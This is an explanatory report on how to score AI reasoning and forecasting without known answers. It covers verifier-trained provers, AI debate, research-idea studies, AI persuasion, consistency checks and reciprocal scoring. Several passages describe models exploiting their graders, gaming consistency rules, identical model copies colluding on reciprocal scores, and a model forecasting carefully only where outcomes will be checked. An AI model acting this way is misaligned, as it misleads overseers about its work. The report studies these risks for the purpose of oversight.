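When m is 1, a correct proof that the prover rates as correct scores 1. A worthless proof scores 0.24 if the prover rates it as worthless and 0 if the prover rates it as perfect.

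As the prover improved, people took longer to find its mistakes. DeepSeek therefore had the verifier examine each new proof many times and kept only the errors that most of the meta-verifier's checks confirmed. A proof received the lowest confirmed score, or 1 if it had no confirmed errors. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and the researchers report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

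If each examination has an independent 5% chance of detecting a flaw, there is about a 4% chance that 64 examinations all miss it. But all 64 will miss it if the verifier can't recognise that kind of flaw.

The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad by checking and rewriting its proofs over many rounds. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the final proofs, so the results are good evidence that a model can learn to find errors without an answer key in fields where experts can check its work.

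### Why informal arguments are harder to grade

A verifier for policy memos would have to be trained on experts' scores, and experts disagree more about policy and conceptual arguments than about proofs. It would also have to identify which objections matter, because every argument about 2056 has gaps, whereas a gap in a proof is a defect that the author can repair. A critic can always object that the future may not resemble the past, and a meta-verifier would have to classify that objection as true.

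A valid proof also guarantees its theorem, whereas a policy argument with no visible error can be wrong because it omits evidence. The booster memo contains no false statements about the evidence, so to find the omission, a critic would have to know about the other four vaccines or guess that they exist.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites findings that AI reviewers focus too much on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviewers do. A model trained on AI reviewers' scores could produce careful work on unimportant questions.

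### Debate

In a debate, two models must defend opposing answers to a question. They take turns presenting arguments and attacking each other's. A judge who knows less than they do reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winner and penalises the loser.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed debate between AI systems in 2018. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose. A full case for a policy may be far too long for a judge to read. If there are ten possible statements at each of six turns, there are a million possible lines of argument, but the debaters follow only one, so the judge reads six statements. If the debater with the true answer can always steer the debate towards the flaw in the other's case, the judge can reach the right verdict without examining the rest.

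Irving and his co-authors compared debate between AI systems with results in complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge with limited computing time who reads a single argument can settle problems in the class NP. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is much larger. In a small demonstration, an image classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 88.9% of the time when debaters chose the pixels and 59.4% of the time without a debate.

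In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that reading one argument for each of two answers didn't help people with hard reading-comprehension questions. Longer exchanges worked better. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned a single adviser who might be defending the wrong answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any arguments, and model judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%.

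In these experiments, the debaters could quote a story that contained the answer. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of tasks in 2024. Debate again beat a single adviser, but it clearly improved on a judge working alone mainly when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Results were mixed on mathematics and logic questions, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debaters arguing about a thirty-year policy can quote trial results and historical records to a judge, but neither debater has a text that contains the answer.

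In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a theoretical weakness of debate called "obfuscated arguments", which are long arguments with a mistake that neither debater can locate. Suppose one debater presents 100 plausible steps. The other knows the conclusion is false, so some step must be wrong, but can't say which. A debater attacking a sound argument could make the same complaint, so the judge can't tell whether the argument is flawed.

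In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a version of debate that partly solves the problem of arguments whose mistakes are too hard to find. One debater, the prover, divides the claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability instead of having to find the mistake. The prover must then pick a probability to challenge, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. Their paper proves that an honest debater can win without much more computation than a dishonest one, provided that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much. An argument that needs 100 independent steps doesn't meet this condition, because raising each step's chance of being right from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance that the whole argument is right from 37% to 90%. Long chains of reasoning about the future may often be this sensitive.

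### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

Researchers can test judgments of a plan by carrying it out. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) did this with 43 ideas for language-processing research that expert reviewers had rated in an earlier study. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24.

Forty-three researchers each received a randomly assigned idea on a topic of their choice and wrote a short paper about it. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. New reviewers rated the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table gives average ratings out of 10.

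| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ideas, before | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| AI ideas, after | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |
| Human ideas, before | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| Human ideas, after | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas were rated significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures beforehand, but their ratings fell significantly more. They ended up with lower ratings than the human ideas, although with only 43 projects this final difference could be due to chance.

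Reviewers who saw only the ideas often assumed the methods would work. Reviewers who saw results also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. One AI idea relied on a dataset that didn't exist. In six AI projects, the researchers replaced an expensive human evaluation with an automatic one, but excluding those projects didn't change the conclusions.

Ratings before execution also predicted little about which ideas within each group would do well. The correlation between overall ratings before and after execution was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas, and for excitement ratings of AI ideas it was −0.32. The groups are too small to distinguish any of these correlations from zero, and disagreement between reviewers makes correlations look weaker than they are. Still, a correlation of 0.16 would make ratings a poor way to select ideas. The top-rated of 100 ideas typically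 has a rating about 2.5 standard deviations above average, but its expected quality after execution would be 0.16 × 2.5, or 0.4, standard deviations above average.

The experts in Goel and colleagues' study made similar predictions. In 73% of comparisons, they expected the trained model's plan to produce better results. Comparing two plans for the same goal may be easier than rating unrelated ideas, but the 73% figure is still based on forecasts. Si and colleagues' study is also limited because it covered only new ways of prompting language models, and later models may propose better ideas.

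### Agents working on open-ended questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whole research projects instead of plans. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

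The reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering and started with sensible ideas, but dropped those ideas after small, weak experiments. One agent tried a few ways of detecting a shift in a model's data and concluded that none could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in similar ways. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) also concludes, from a separate evaluation, that current agents are closer to engineering optimizers than to independent researchers.

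The agents also received reviews from AI systems, which makes the study a small test of AI critics. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it found many of the problems that the experts later raised. But its usual verdict was "weak reject", milder than the experts' verdicts, and it listed serious flaws alongside many minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats. An outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports.

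Both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewers recognise good work or reject everything. The experts also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

The original authors served as judges because ordinary peer review is inconsistent. In both 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS machine learning conference had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

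### Rewards for seeming right

A model that trains on a judge's verdict can improve its reward by being right or by being convincing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how convincing current models can be. In 18,978 text conversations, AI systems and people tried to change participants' minds, mostly about British policy questions. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters who had chosen the topics and prepared for them. They also increased charity donations, relative to a neutral conversation, by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

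The AI system's persuasive advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The share of a speaker's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the speaker had lied or made things up.

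If overseers judge policy memos the same way, training on their verdicts would reward adding claims, true or not. The AI systems' effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. An overseer who rates a memo right after reading it gives the reward when the effect is strongest.

These participants were ordinary survey volunteers in short conversations, with no opposing speaker and no request to check the claims. A trained overseer with time and sources should therefore do better. Model judges don't tire of checking, but they can be too lenient. Goel and colleagues found this when they used smaller models as graders, until they had the models list a plan's weaknesses first. Yang and colleagues warn that as feedback depends less on independent evidence, it becomes easier to exploit and its errors become more likely to coincide.

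### Making graders harder to fool

In a debate, each side has a reason to point out the other's false claims, which helps the judge. Word limits should also help, since a debater who can make 37 claims in one conversation may leave an opponent too little time to answer them all. But even with a word limit, the AI system was as persuasive as the best human debaters, so the limit doesn't make a judge accurate.

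Developers can also keep some graders out of training, preferably ones from other companies. If the training grader's scores rise while the others' don't, as Goel and colleagues found, the model is probably exploiting its grader. This check fails if all the graders share a weakness, such as a preference for specific-sounding detail.

Developers could also test a critic on policy memos with planted errors, as Carlsmith suggested for philosophical arguments. They should include unaltered memos, because a critic that objects to everything would find every planted error. Such a test would have shown what the AI reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study could do. But people can plant only the kinds of mistakes they have thought of, so a high detection rate is weaker evidence that the critic would notice a consideration everyone has missed.

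The most direct check is to carry out a random sample of the plans and compare the results with the ratings. Si and colleagues' 43 projects took about 4,400 hours of expert work. The researchers suggest training a model on records of past experiments to predict which ideas will work, and using its predictions as rewards. This could suit research that takes months, because the predictions could be corrected as new results arrive. But a health ministry choosing a thirty-year vaccine policy can't try a random sample of the options first.

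## Scoring forecasts against one another

Researchers can score a thirty-year forecast on the day someone makes it, without judging the argument behind it. A consistency check tests whether one forecaster's probabilities for related questions follow the rules of probability. In reciprocal scoring, researchers pay forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will forecast.

### Mistakes that show without an answer key

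Suppose a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. No team can win without getting through the group stage, so at least one forecast is wrong. A tester can tell this before the first match, but can't tell which forecast is wrong.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this idea into a general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. The tester picks questions whose true answers must satisfy a known relation, whatever those answers are, and looks for cases where the model's answers violate it. A violation proves that the model made a mistake, but finding none is much weaker evidence that its answers are correct.

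The method was first tested on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human. If a position has no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board can't change who is winning. Leela rates positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and on 0.6% of 200,000 such positions its ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25, so at least one of the ratings had to be wrong. Searching eight times as many positions per move reduced these inconsistencies by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

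Language models did worse. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 sometimes forecast that a sporting record would get worse from one year to the next, which can't happen.

### Four rules for probabilities

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built an automatic test from ten rules, four of which are in the table. F(P) is the probability the forecaster gives P. In the examples, P is "country A tests a nuclear weapon by 2050", Q is the same statement about its rival, country B, and each has a probability of 0.2.

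| Rule | What must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1 |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(P in other words) | 0.2 for "tests a weapon" and for "carries out a nuclear test" |
| Conditional probability | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |
| Expected evidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.2 |

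The forecaster answers each question separately, without seeing the others.

### Measuring inconsistency by a guaranteed profit

A model that outputs 48% on one run and 50% on the next violates the paraphrase rule only slightly. Paleka and colleagues measure the severity of a violation by calculating how much money a trader could make from it.

Suppose a forecaster gives the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance each of winning the same election, and is willing to bet at those odds. A trader sells the forecaster two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if the Democrats win and one that pays $1 if the Republicans win. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, so the profit is at least 20 cents whoever wins. Traders call a guaranteed profit like this arbitrage.

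At fixed prices, the trader could repeat the bet forever and make unlimited money. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market in which each bet moves the price. A trader who moves an event's probability from p₀ to p₁ earns

ln p₁ − ln p₀ if the event happens

ln(1 − p₁) − ln(1 − p₀) if it doesn't.

The violation, V, is the largest profit in dollars that the trader can guarantee. If the forecaster gives an event probability a and its negation probability b, then

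V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.6, this is

V = −2 ln(√0.2 + √0.3) = −2 ln(0.9949) ≈ 0.01.

The trader earns this cent by moving the two probabilities to about 0.45 and 0.55. If the event happens, the trader loses 10.6 cents on the first question and gains 11.7 on the second. If it doesn't happen, the trader gains 9.6 cents on the first and loses 8.6 on the second.

Paleka and colleagues count a violation of 0.01 or more as a failure. Their measure penalizes the same discrepancy more heavily when the probabilities are near 0 and 1. For example, probabilities of 0.11 for an event and 0.99 for its negation exceed a total of 1 by only 0.1, but their violation is 0.057. This suits rare catastrophes, because the first answer implies a risk of 11% and the second a risk of 1%.

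A second measure compares the mismatch with the random error of a forecaster who simulates the world 400 times and counts how often each event occurs.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

To find out whether consistency predicts accuracy, Paleka and colleagues needed questions that would soon resolve. They took 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and generated 1,000 from news articles. All resolved between May and August 2024, after the models' training data ended.

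The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, o1-mini and o1-preview, most of them both with and without written reasoning. Each set-up answered 5,000 groups of related questions, 500 for each rule, except o1-preview, which answered only 50 per rule because of its cost. They dropped set-ups that forecast worse than a constant 50%, then correlated the average violation with the Brier score across the rest. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

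| Rule | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

These figures use the profit measure. The researchers calculated 40 correlations for single rules, across two measures and two sets of questions, and only this 0.92 exceeded 0.9. Picking the highest of 40 exaggerates the link, but the conditional rule's correlations were high in all four of its tests, from 0.69 to 0.92. The negation rule was a poor guide on the news questions.

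The sample was also small, with at most 15 set-ups, several of which used the same model. Even if all 15 had been independent, a correlation would have had to reach about 0.51 to be statistically significant.

Better models may simply do better at everything. The models' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. The conditional rule predicted accuracy better than those error rates did, so it probably adds some information. But every forecasting question resolved within months, and the link between the rule and accuracy could be weaker over 25 years, when accuracy depends more on knowing which trends will last.

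### The 2028 benchmark

Paleka and colleagues also wrote a test for longer forecasts. A language model generated 900 questions that resolve by 2028, such as whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union. The researchers built 3,000 checks from these questions, 300 for each rule.

When GPT-4o reasoned in writing, it failed 49% of the negation checks and 66% of the conditional checks, but only 7% of the checks in which one event implies another, as in the World Cup example. A developer can run all 3,000 checks on a new model in an afternoon and compare its results with those of older models.

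The questions had no answers when the benchmark came out, so a model trained on them then had no answers to memorise. A developer could still train a model to pass these checks, so Paleka and colleagues suggest that future versions keep some questions secret. They call the benchmark a working prototype. Once its questions resolve, researchers can test whether the models that were most consistent in 2024 were also the most accurate over three years.

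### Forcing a forecaster to be consistent

If consistent forecasters are more accurate, making a forecaster consistent might improve it. Paleka and colleagues tried this with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. For each question, the program

1. writes related questions that fall under one of the rules;
2. gets the model's forecast for each;
3. finds the consistent probabilities that a trader would move them to;
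4. returns the new probability for the original question.

It can repeat this on its own output. The table shows GPT-4o-mini on the news questions after four rounds.

| Rule enforced | Failures of that rule | Average violation of all ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 43% → 9% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 27% → 3% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 43% → 6% and 27% → 2% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
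| Expected evidence | 27% → 20% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Paleka and colleagues conclude that making forecasts obey one consistency rule doesn't reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other rules. Enforcing the negation rule made both worse, while enforcing the paraphrase or expected evidence rule made both slightly better.

Adjusting a forecast to satisfy one rule can break another because the program changes each forecast separately. Suppose a model gives P a probability of 0.5, Q given P 0.4, and both together 0.2. These satisfy the conditional rule, since 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the program then compares P with its negation, raises P to 0.6, and leaves the other two unchanged, the product becomes 0.24 and no longer matches the forecast of 0.2 for both together.

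Accuracy could get worse even though the trader's profit is guaranteed, because the guarantee covers the related questions taken together, while the Brier scores in the table cover only the original questions. In the earlier example, if the event happens, the correction makes the forecast for the original question worse and the forecast for its negation better by slightly more. Enforcing negation therefore improves the scores only if the model answers the negated question about as well as the original. If the model misreads negated questions, the correction mixes bad forecasts into good ones. Rewording a question is less likely to confuse a model than negating it, and averaging two sensible answers removes some noise.

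Enforcing all ten rules at once might work better, but it takes 49 calls to a language model per question. Four rounds would take 49⁴ calls, or nearly six million, which Paleka and colleagues estimated would cost about $2,500 per question.

Forecasts can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. One forecaster may put the yearly risk of nuclear war at 1% and another at 0.1%, and both can answer every related question without contradicting themselves. No consistency check can show which forecast is more accurate.

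### Predicting another group's median

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose recruiting forecasters with strong records and dividing them into two groups that can't communicate. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast, and the prize shrinks with the squared distance between the prediction and that median.

The score never depends on the outcome, so the organisers can pay the prizes as soon as both groups have finished. They can also ask about counterfactuals, such as how many people would die with and without a policy.

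Karger and colleagues give the example of three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could do no work and all say 0, search the web briefly and all say 100 million, or build careful models and all say 500 million. Once they agree on any of these numbers, none of them gains by being the only one to change their answer. But if one is known to do careful work whatever the others do, and careful work leads everyone to the same figure, the others have to work carefully too to win the prize. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

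### The experiment

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups. All of them forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and new COVID-19 cases in India. The researchers told one group that they would score its forecasts against the outcomes, and told another that they would score its forecasts against those of a panel of superforecasters. The five best forecasters in each of these two groups would win $100. In the control group, five people would win $100 by lottery. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

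The table gives median errors on a scale where 0 is the control group's mean and lower is better. The mean is well above the median because a few people made very large errors.

| How the researchers scored them | People | Error of best guess | Error across the whole range | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
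| Against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

Reciprocal scoring worked as well as outcome scoring for best guesses, and both worked better than no scoring. When participants also had to say how high or low the quantity might go, those scored against outcomes did slightly better (p = 0.03).

This is good evidence that people try about as hard to match a skilled panel as to match reality, but weaker evidence about questions that never resolve. The forecasts covered less than four weeks, and the researchers promised the superforecasters on the panel prizes for accuracy against the real outcomes. The participants were therefore predicting a panel that had an outcome to aim at, whereas neither group would have one on a question about 2100.

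### Ranking pandemic policies

The second study scored forecasts without using outcomes. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with excellent records estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die under each of 13 policies. They had to assume that the government adopted the policy immediately and that nothing else changed.

That assumption avoids a form of confounding. Without it, a forecaster estimating how many people will die if the government requires masks may give a high number because governments tend to require masks when many people are dying. The forecaster could then predict more deaths with the mandate while believing that masks save lives.

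The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to work best, preventing over 40,000 deaths.

Later research supports the forecasters' view that banning large gatherings did relatively little. But several studies found only weak evidence that stay-at-home orders worked, and the forecasters had ranked these as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues point out that the order in their question was stricter than most real American ones.

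### When everyone makes the same mistake

Two groups can agree because they are both wrong in the same way, as in the pandemic study. The forecasters' median estimate for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, but nearly 379,000 people died. For 2021, their median was about 110,000, and they put the chance of more than 300,000 at only 5%. The count was already close to 317,000 by the end of September. These errors concern one pandemic, so they don't show that such panels are usually wrong, but the teams' agreement gave no sign of them.

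The paper's mathematical model excludes this problem by assuming that each forecaster has an independent and unbiased clue about the truth, θ. A forecaster who reports f loses α(f − θ)² for missing the truth, because she cares about being right, and π(f − m)² for missing the others' average, m, because that average determines her prize. Under this assumption, her best guess about the truth is also her best guess about the average, so she does best by reporting it.

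Suppose instead that everyone else's estimate is too high by b. If she doesn't know this and her own clue has the same bias, she repeats the error and still gets a good score. If she does know it, and t is her best estimate of the truth, her best report is

f = t + b × π/(α + π).

If a forecaster cares four times as much about the prize as about the truth, her forecast will include 80% of an error she has already spotted.

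Some forecasters in the pandemic study did something like this. In an anonymous survey, 7 of 19 admitted sometimes reporting forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, by about 15% on average. Seven also reported treating their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was objectively inaccurate.

Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect their peers to be biased. This is reasonable for short-range questions, where someone's record can be checked for past bias, but less convincing for questions about 2100, because nobody has a record of forecasting that far ahead.

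A forecaster who finds an important but obscure fact might also ignore it, expecting the other team to miss it. Karger and colleagues reply that a large team probably won't miss it. If each of 50 members has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, and they share what they find, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or 0.5%. But Karger and colleagues' own pandemic teams had about 12 members, which raises the chance to 28%, and people who read the same newspapers don't search independently.

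Forecasters might also do little work or collude with a friend in the other group. Organisers can discourage this by hiding who is in which group, using more than two groups, and having outside judges grade the forecasters' written reasons.

### Existential risks

The 2022 persuasion tournament used a version of this method, offering bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the participants who best predicted other people's views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

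This could mean that people who understand others' views also judge the risks better. But people often assume that others think as they do, so someone whose views are close to the majority's will predict the majority well without any special insight. In their 2025 paper on the tournament, Karger and colleagues report that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was about the distant future. That fits the second explanation, although it could also mean that these participants had misjudged the arguments. In either case, a developer who used this score to choose which forecasters to trust would have favoured the less worried side.

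The wording of a question can also shift everyone's answers in the same direction. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that when the institute surveyed the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by about six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters. If both groups in a reciprocal tournament answer in percentages, their forecasts could agree closely and still depend heavily on the answer format. Researchers would catch this with a paraphrase check if they asked the question in both formats.

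In their 2022 paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues suggest using reciprocal scores to evaluate probabilities, identify insightful explanations, and judge which policies would reduce a risk. They argue that the method would be worth using even if it brought only modest improvements over one to five years. The institute plans to compare participants' accuracy through 2050, which should eventually show whether people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting the future.

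### If a model trained on these scores

A consistency score measures whether a model's forecasts fit together. Paleka and colleagues propose using this score as a training signal, or training a model on ArbitrageForecaster's corrected answers. But they warn that a model could learn to pass the consistency checks without forecasting any better.

The simplest way to game the rules is to answer 50% to every question. This satisfies the negation, paraphrase and expected evidence rules but fails the conditional rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5, so a developer can prevent it by using more rules. It is harder to prevent a model from basing its forecasts on a single future in which little changes. Such a model would give a probability close to 1 to everything in that future and close to 0 to everything else, and its answers would satisfy all ten rules almost perfectly.

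Training a model for accuracy may improve its consistency more than training it for consistency improves its accuracy. When researchers used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model to answer forecasting questions with known answers, its long-range forecasts also became much more consistent.

A reciprocal score measures how well a model predicts a panel's forecasts. If the panel consists of people, the model learns to imitate their forecasts, including their shared mistakes, much as MONA's adviser learns its overseers' expectations. If the panel consists of copies of the model, they could all learn to give the same answer without doing any research. Hiding who is in which group wouldn't help, because identical copies don't need to communicate to agree. Models from different companies would make a better panel, though they were trained on much of the same text.

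The model that predicts no change could do well on both scores if the panel had learned to do the same. Developers could discourage this by having an adversary look for new checks that the model fails, as Paleka and colleagues suggest, and by mixing in questions that resolve soon. But the model can use the date in a question to tell whether its answer will ever be compared with an outcome, so it could learn to forecast carefully for next month but not for 2056.

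## Learning from short-range and past questions

Step labels, approval and consistency scores let developers train models without long-range outcomes. Developers could instead use outcomes from questions that resolve within weeks or have already resolved, and hope that what a model learns also helps with questions about 2056. They could also link short forecasts into a chain that ends at a distant outcome.

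### Training on forecasts that have resolved

A question such as whether a court will rule against a company by March is hard to answer in January but easy to check in April. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used 5,120 questions of this kind to train Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. The researchers work at Lightning Rod Labs, which sells forecasting systems.

For each question, they froze a collection of news articles at some date and generated a yes-or-no question about what would happen afterwards. Qwen3 saw only articles from before that date, reasoned in writing and gave a probability p. A separate model then read later news to settle the outcome, without seeing the forecast. The reward was the logarithmic score:

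reward = ln p if the event happened, and ln(1 − p) if it didn't.

Qwen3 made four forecasts for each question, and training compared each forecast's reward with the average reward of the four. Suppose the forecasts are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the event's true probability is 0.7.

| Forecast | Reward minus average, if it happens | Reward minus average, if it doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
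| 0.6 | −0.21 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | −0.06 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | −0.79 | −0.10 |

If the event happens, training on this one question favours 0.9. Over many such questions, it favours 0.7, the honest answer.

GRPO, the training method described earlier, normally also divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, but Turtel and colleagues left this step out. The rewards are much more spread out when the event doesn't happen, so dividing would shrink the penalty for a confident miss. In this example, the expected value of forecasting 0.9 would rise to 0.44 and that of forecasting 0.7 would fall to −0.09, which would teach the model to be overconfident.

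They tested the model on 500 new questions generated from news and on 293 that people had written for Metaculus. The table gives Brier scores.

| | Qwen3-32B before training | Qwen3-32B after training | Qwen3-235B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus questions | 0.247 | 0.179 | 0.211 |
| News questions | 0.243 | 0.198 | 0.226 |

On the Metaculus questions, the score improved by 27%, and the trained model beat one seven times its size. But the model's score was poor before training, given that answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. Part of the improvement was in calibration, as the average gap between the stated probabilities and the frequency of events fell from 0.22 to 0.10. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model helped much less, so the gain didn't come just from averaging out noise.

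The test forecasts began in February 2025, two months before Alibaba released Qwen3, so the model's original training data could have covered a few of the events. Its poor scores before further training make it unlikely that the data contained much about them. All the questions resolved within days or several weeks.

### Open-ended questions from the news

A model with bad reasoning can still get a yes-or-no question right half the time, and training then reinforces the bad reasoning. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a model mainly on questions without a fixed list of answers, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025.

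Researchers had one language model draft about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles, and another discard the bad ones and rewrite those that gave away the answer. About 52,000 questions remained. The filtering mattered because more than 40% of the questions that passed the earlier checks contained the answer in their own text. Training on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

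The model gave an answer and a probability q that the answer was right. Its reward was

2 − (1 − q)² if the answer was right, and −q² if it was wrong.

This reward adds one point for a right answer to a version of the Brier score. If the answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a probability q, the expected reward is p + 2pq − q². This is highest when q equals p, so the model still does best by stating its honest probability.

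The extra point for a correct answer encourages the model to guess. Without it, a guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated with 10% confidence, has an expected reward of only 0.01, barely more than the 0 for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. A model trained without the extra point answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. With the point, the same guess has an expected reward of 0.11, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. Rewarding only correct answers, with no Brier score, made the model's probabilities very unreliable.

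Chandak and colleagues tested the resulting 8-billion-parameter model, OpenForecaster, on 302 questions that resolved between May and August 2025, drawn from news outlets they hadn't used in training. It had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model 15 times its size, though several larger models gave the right answer more often.

OpenForecaster could read extracts from articles published at least a month before each question resolved, so the test measured forecasts about a month ahead, or a few months past the end of the model's training data. Chandak and colleagues also ran the previous section's consistency checks on its forecasts for questions up to 2028. Violations fell by 44% on the profit measure and 19% on the other. It is not yet known whether those forecasts also became more accurate.

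*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out that an outcome is a noisy label and that many events have few precedents for a model to learn from. A model can also earn rewards for forecasts without reasoning well, so Lee and colleagues suggest asking it subquestions and adding other rewards to the one for the final forecast. This would bring some process supervision back into training on outcomes.

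### AI forecasters in late 2026

Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested twelve models on 464 Metaculus questions from the second half of 2024. The best, OpenAI's o3, scored 0.135 on the main set, clearly worse than experts Metaculus had paid to forecast some of the same questions. On average, the questions resolved 38 days after the forecast. Metaculus (2026) said in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

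AI caught up sooner than that on some tests. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems and skilled human forecasters were statistically indistinguishable on ForecastBench, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*. On 5 September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winning system's developer had spent less than 150 hours on it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems.

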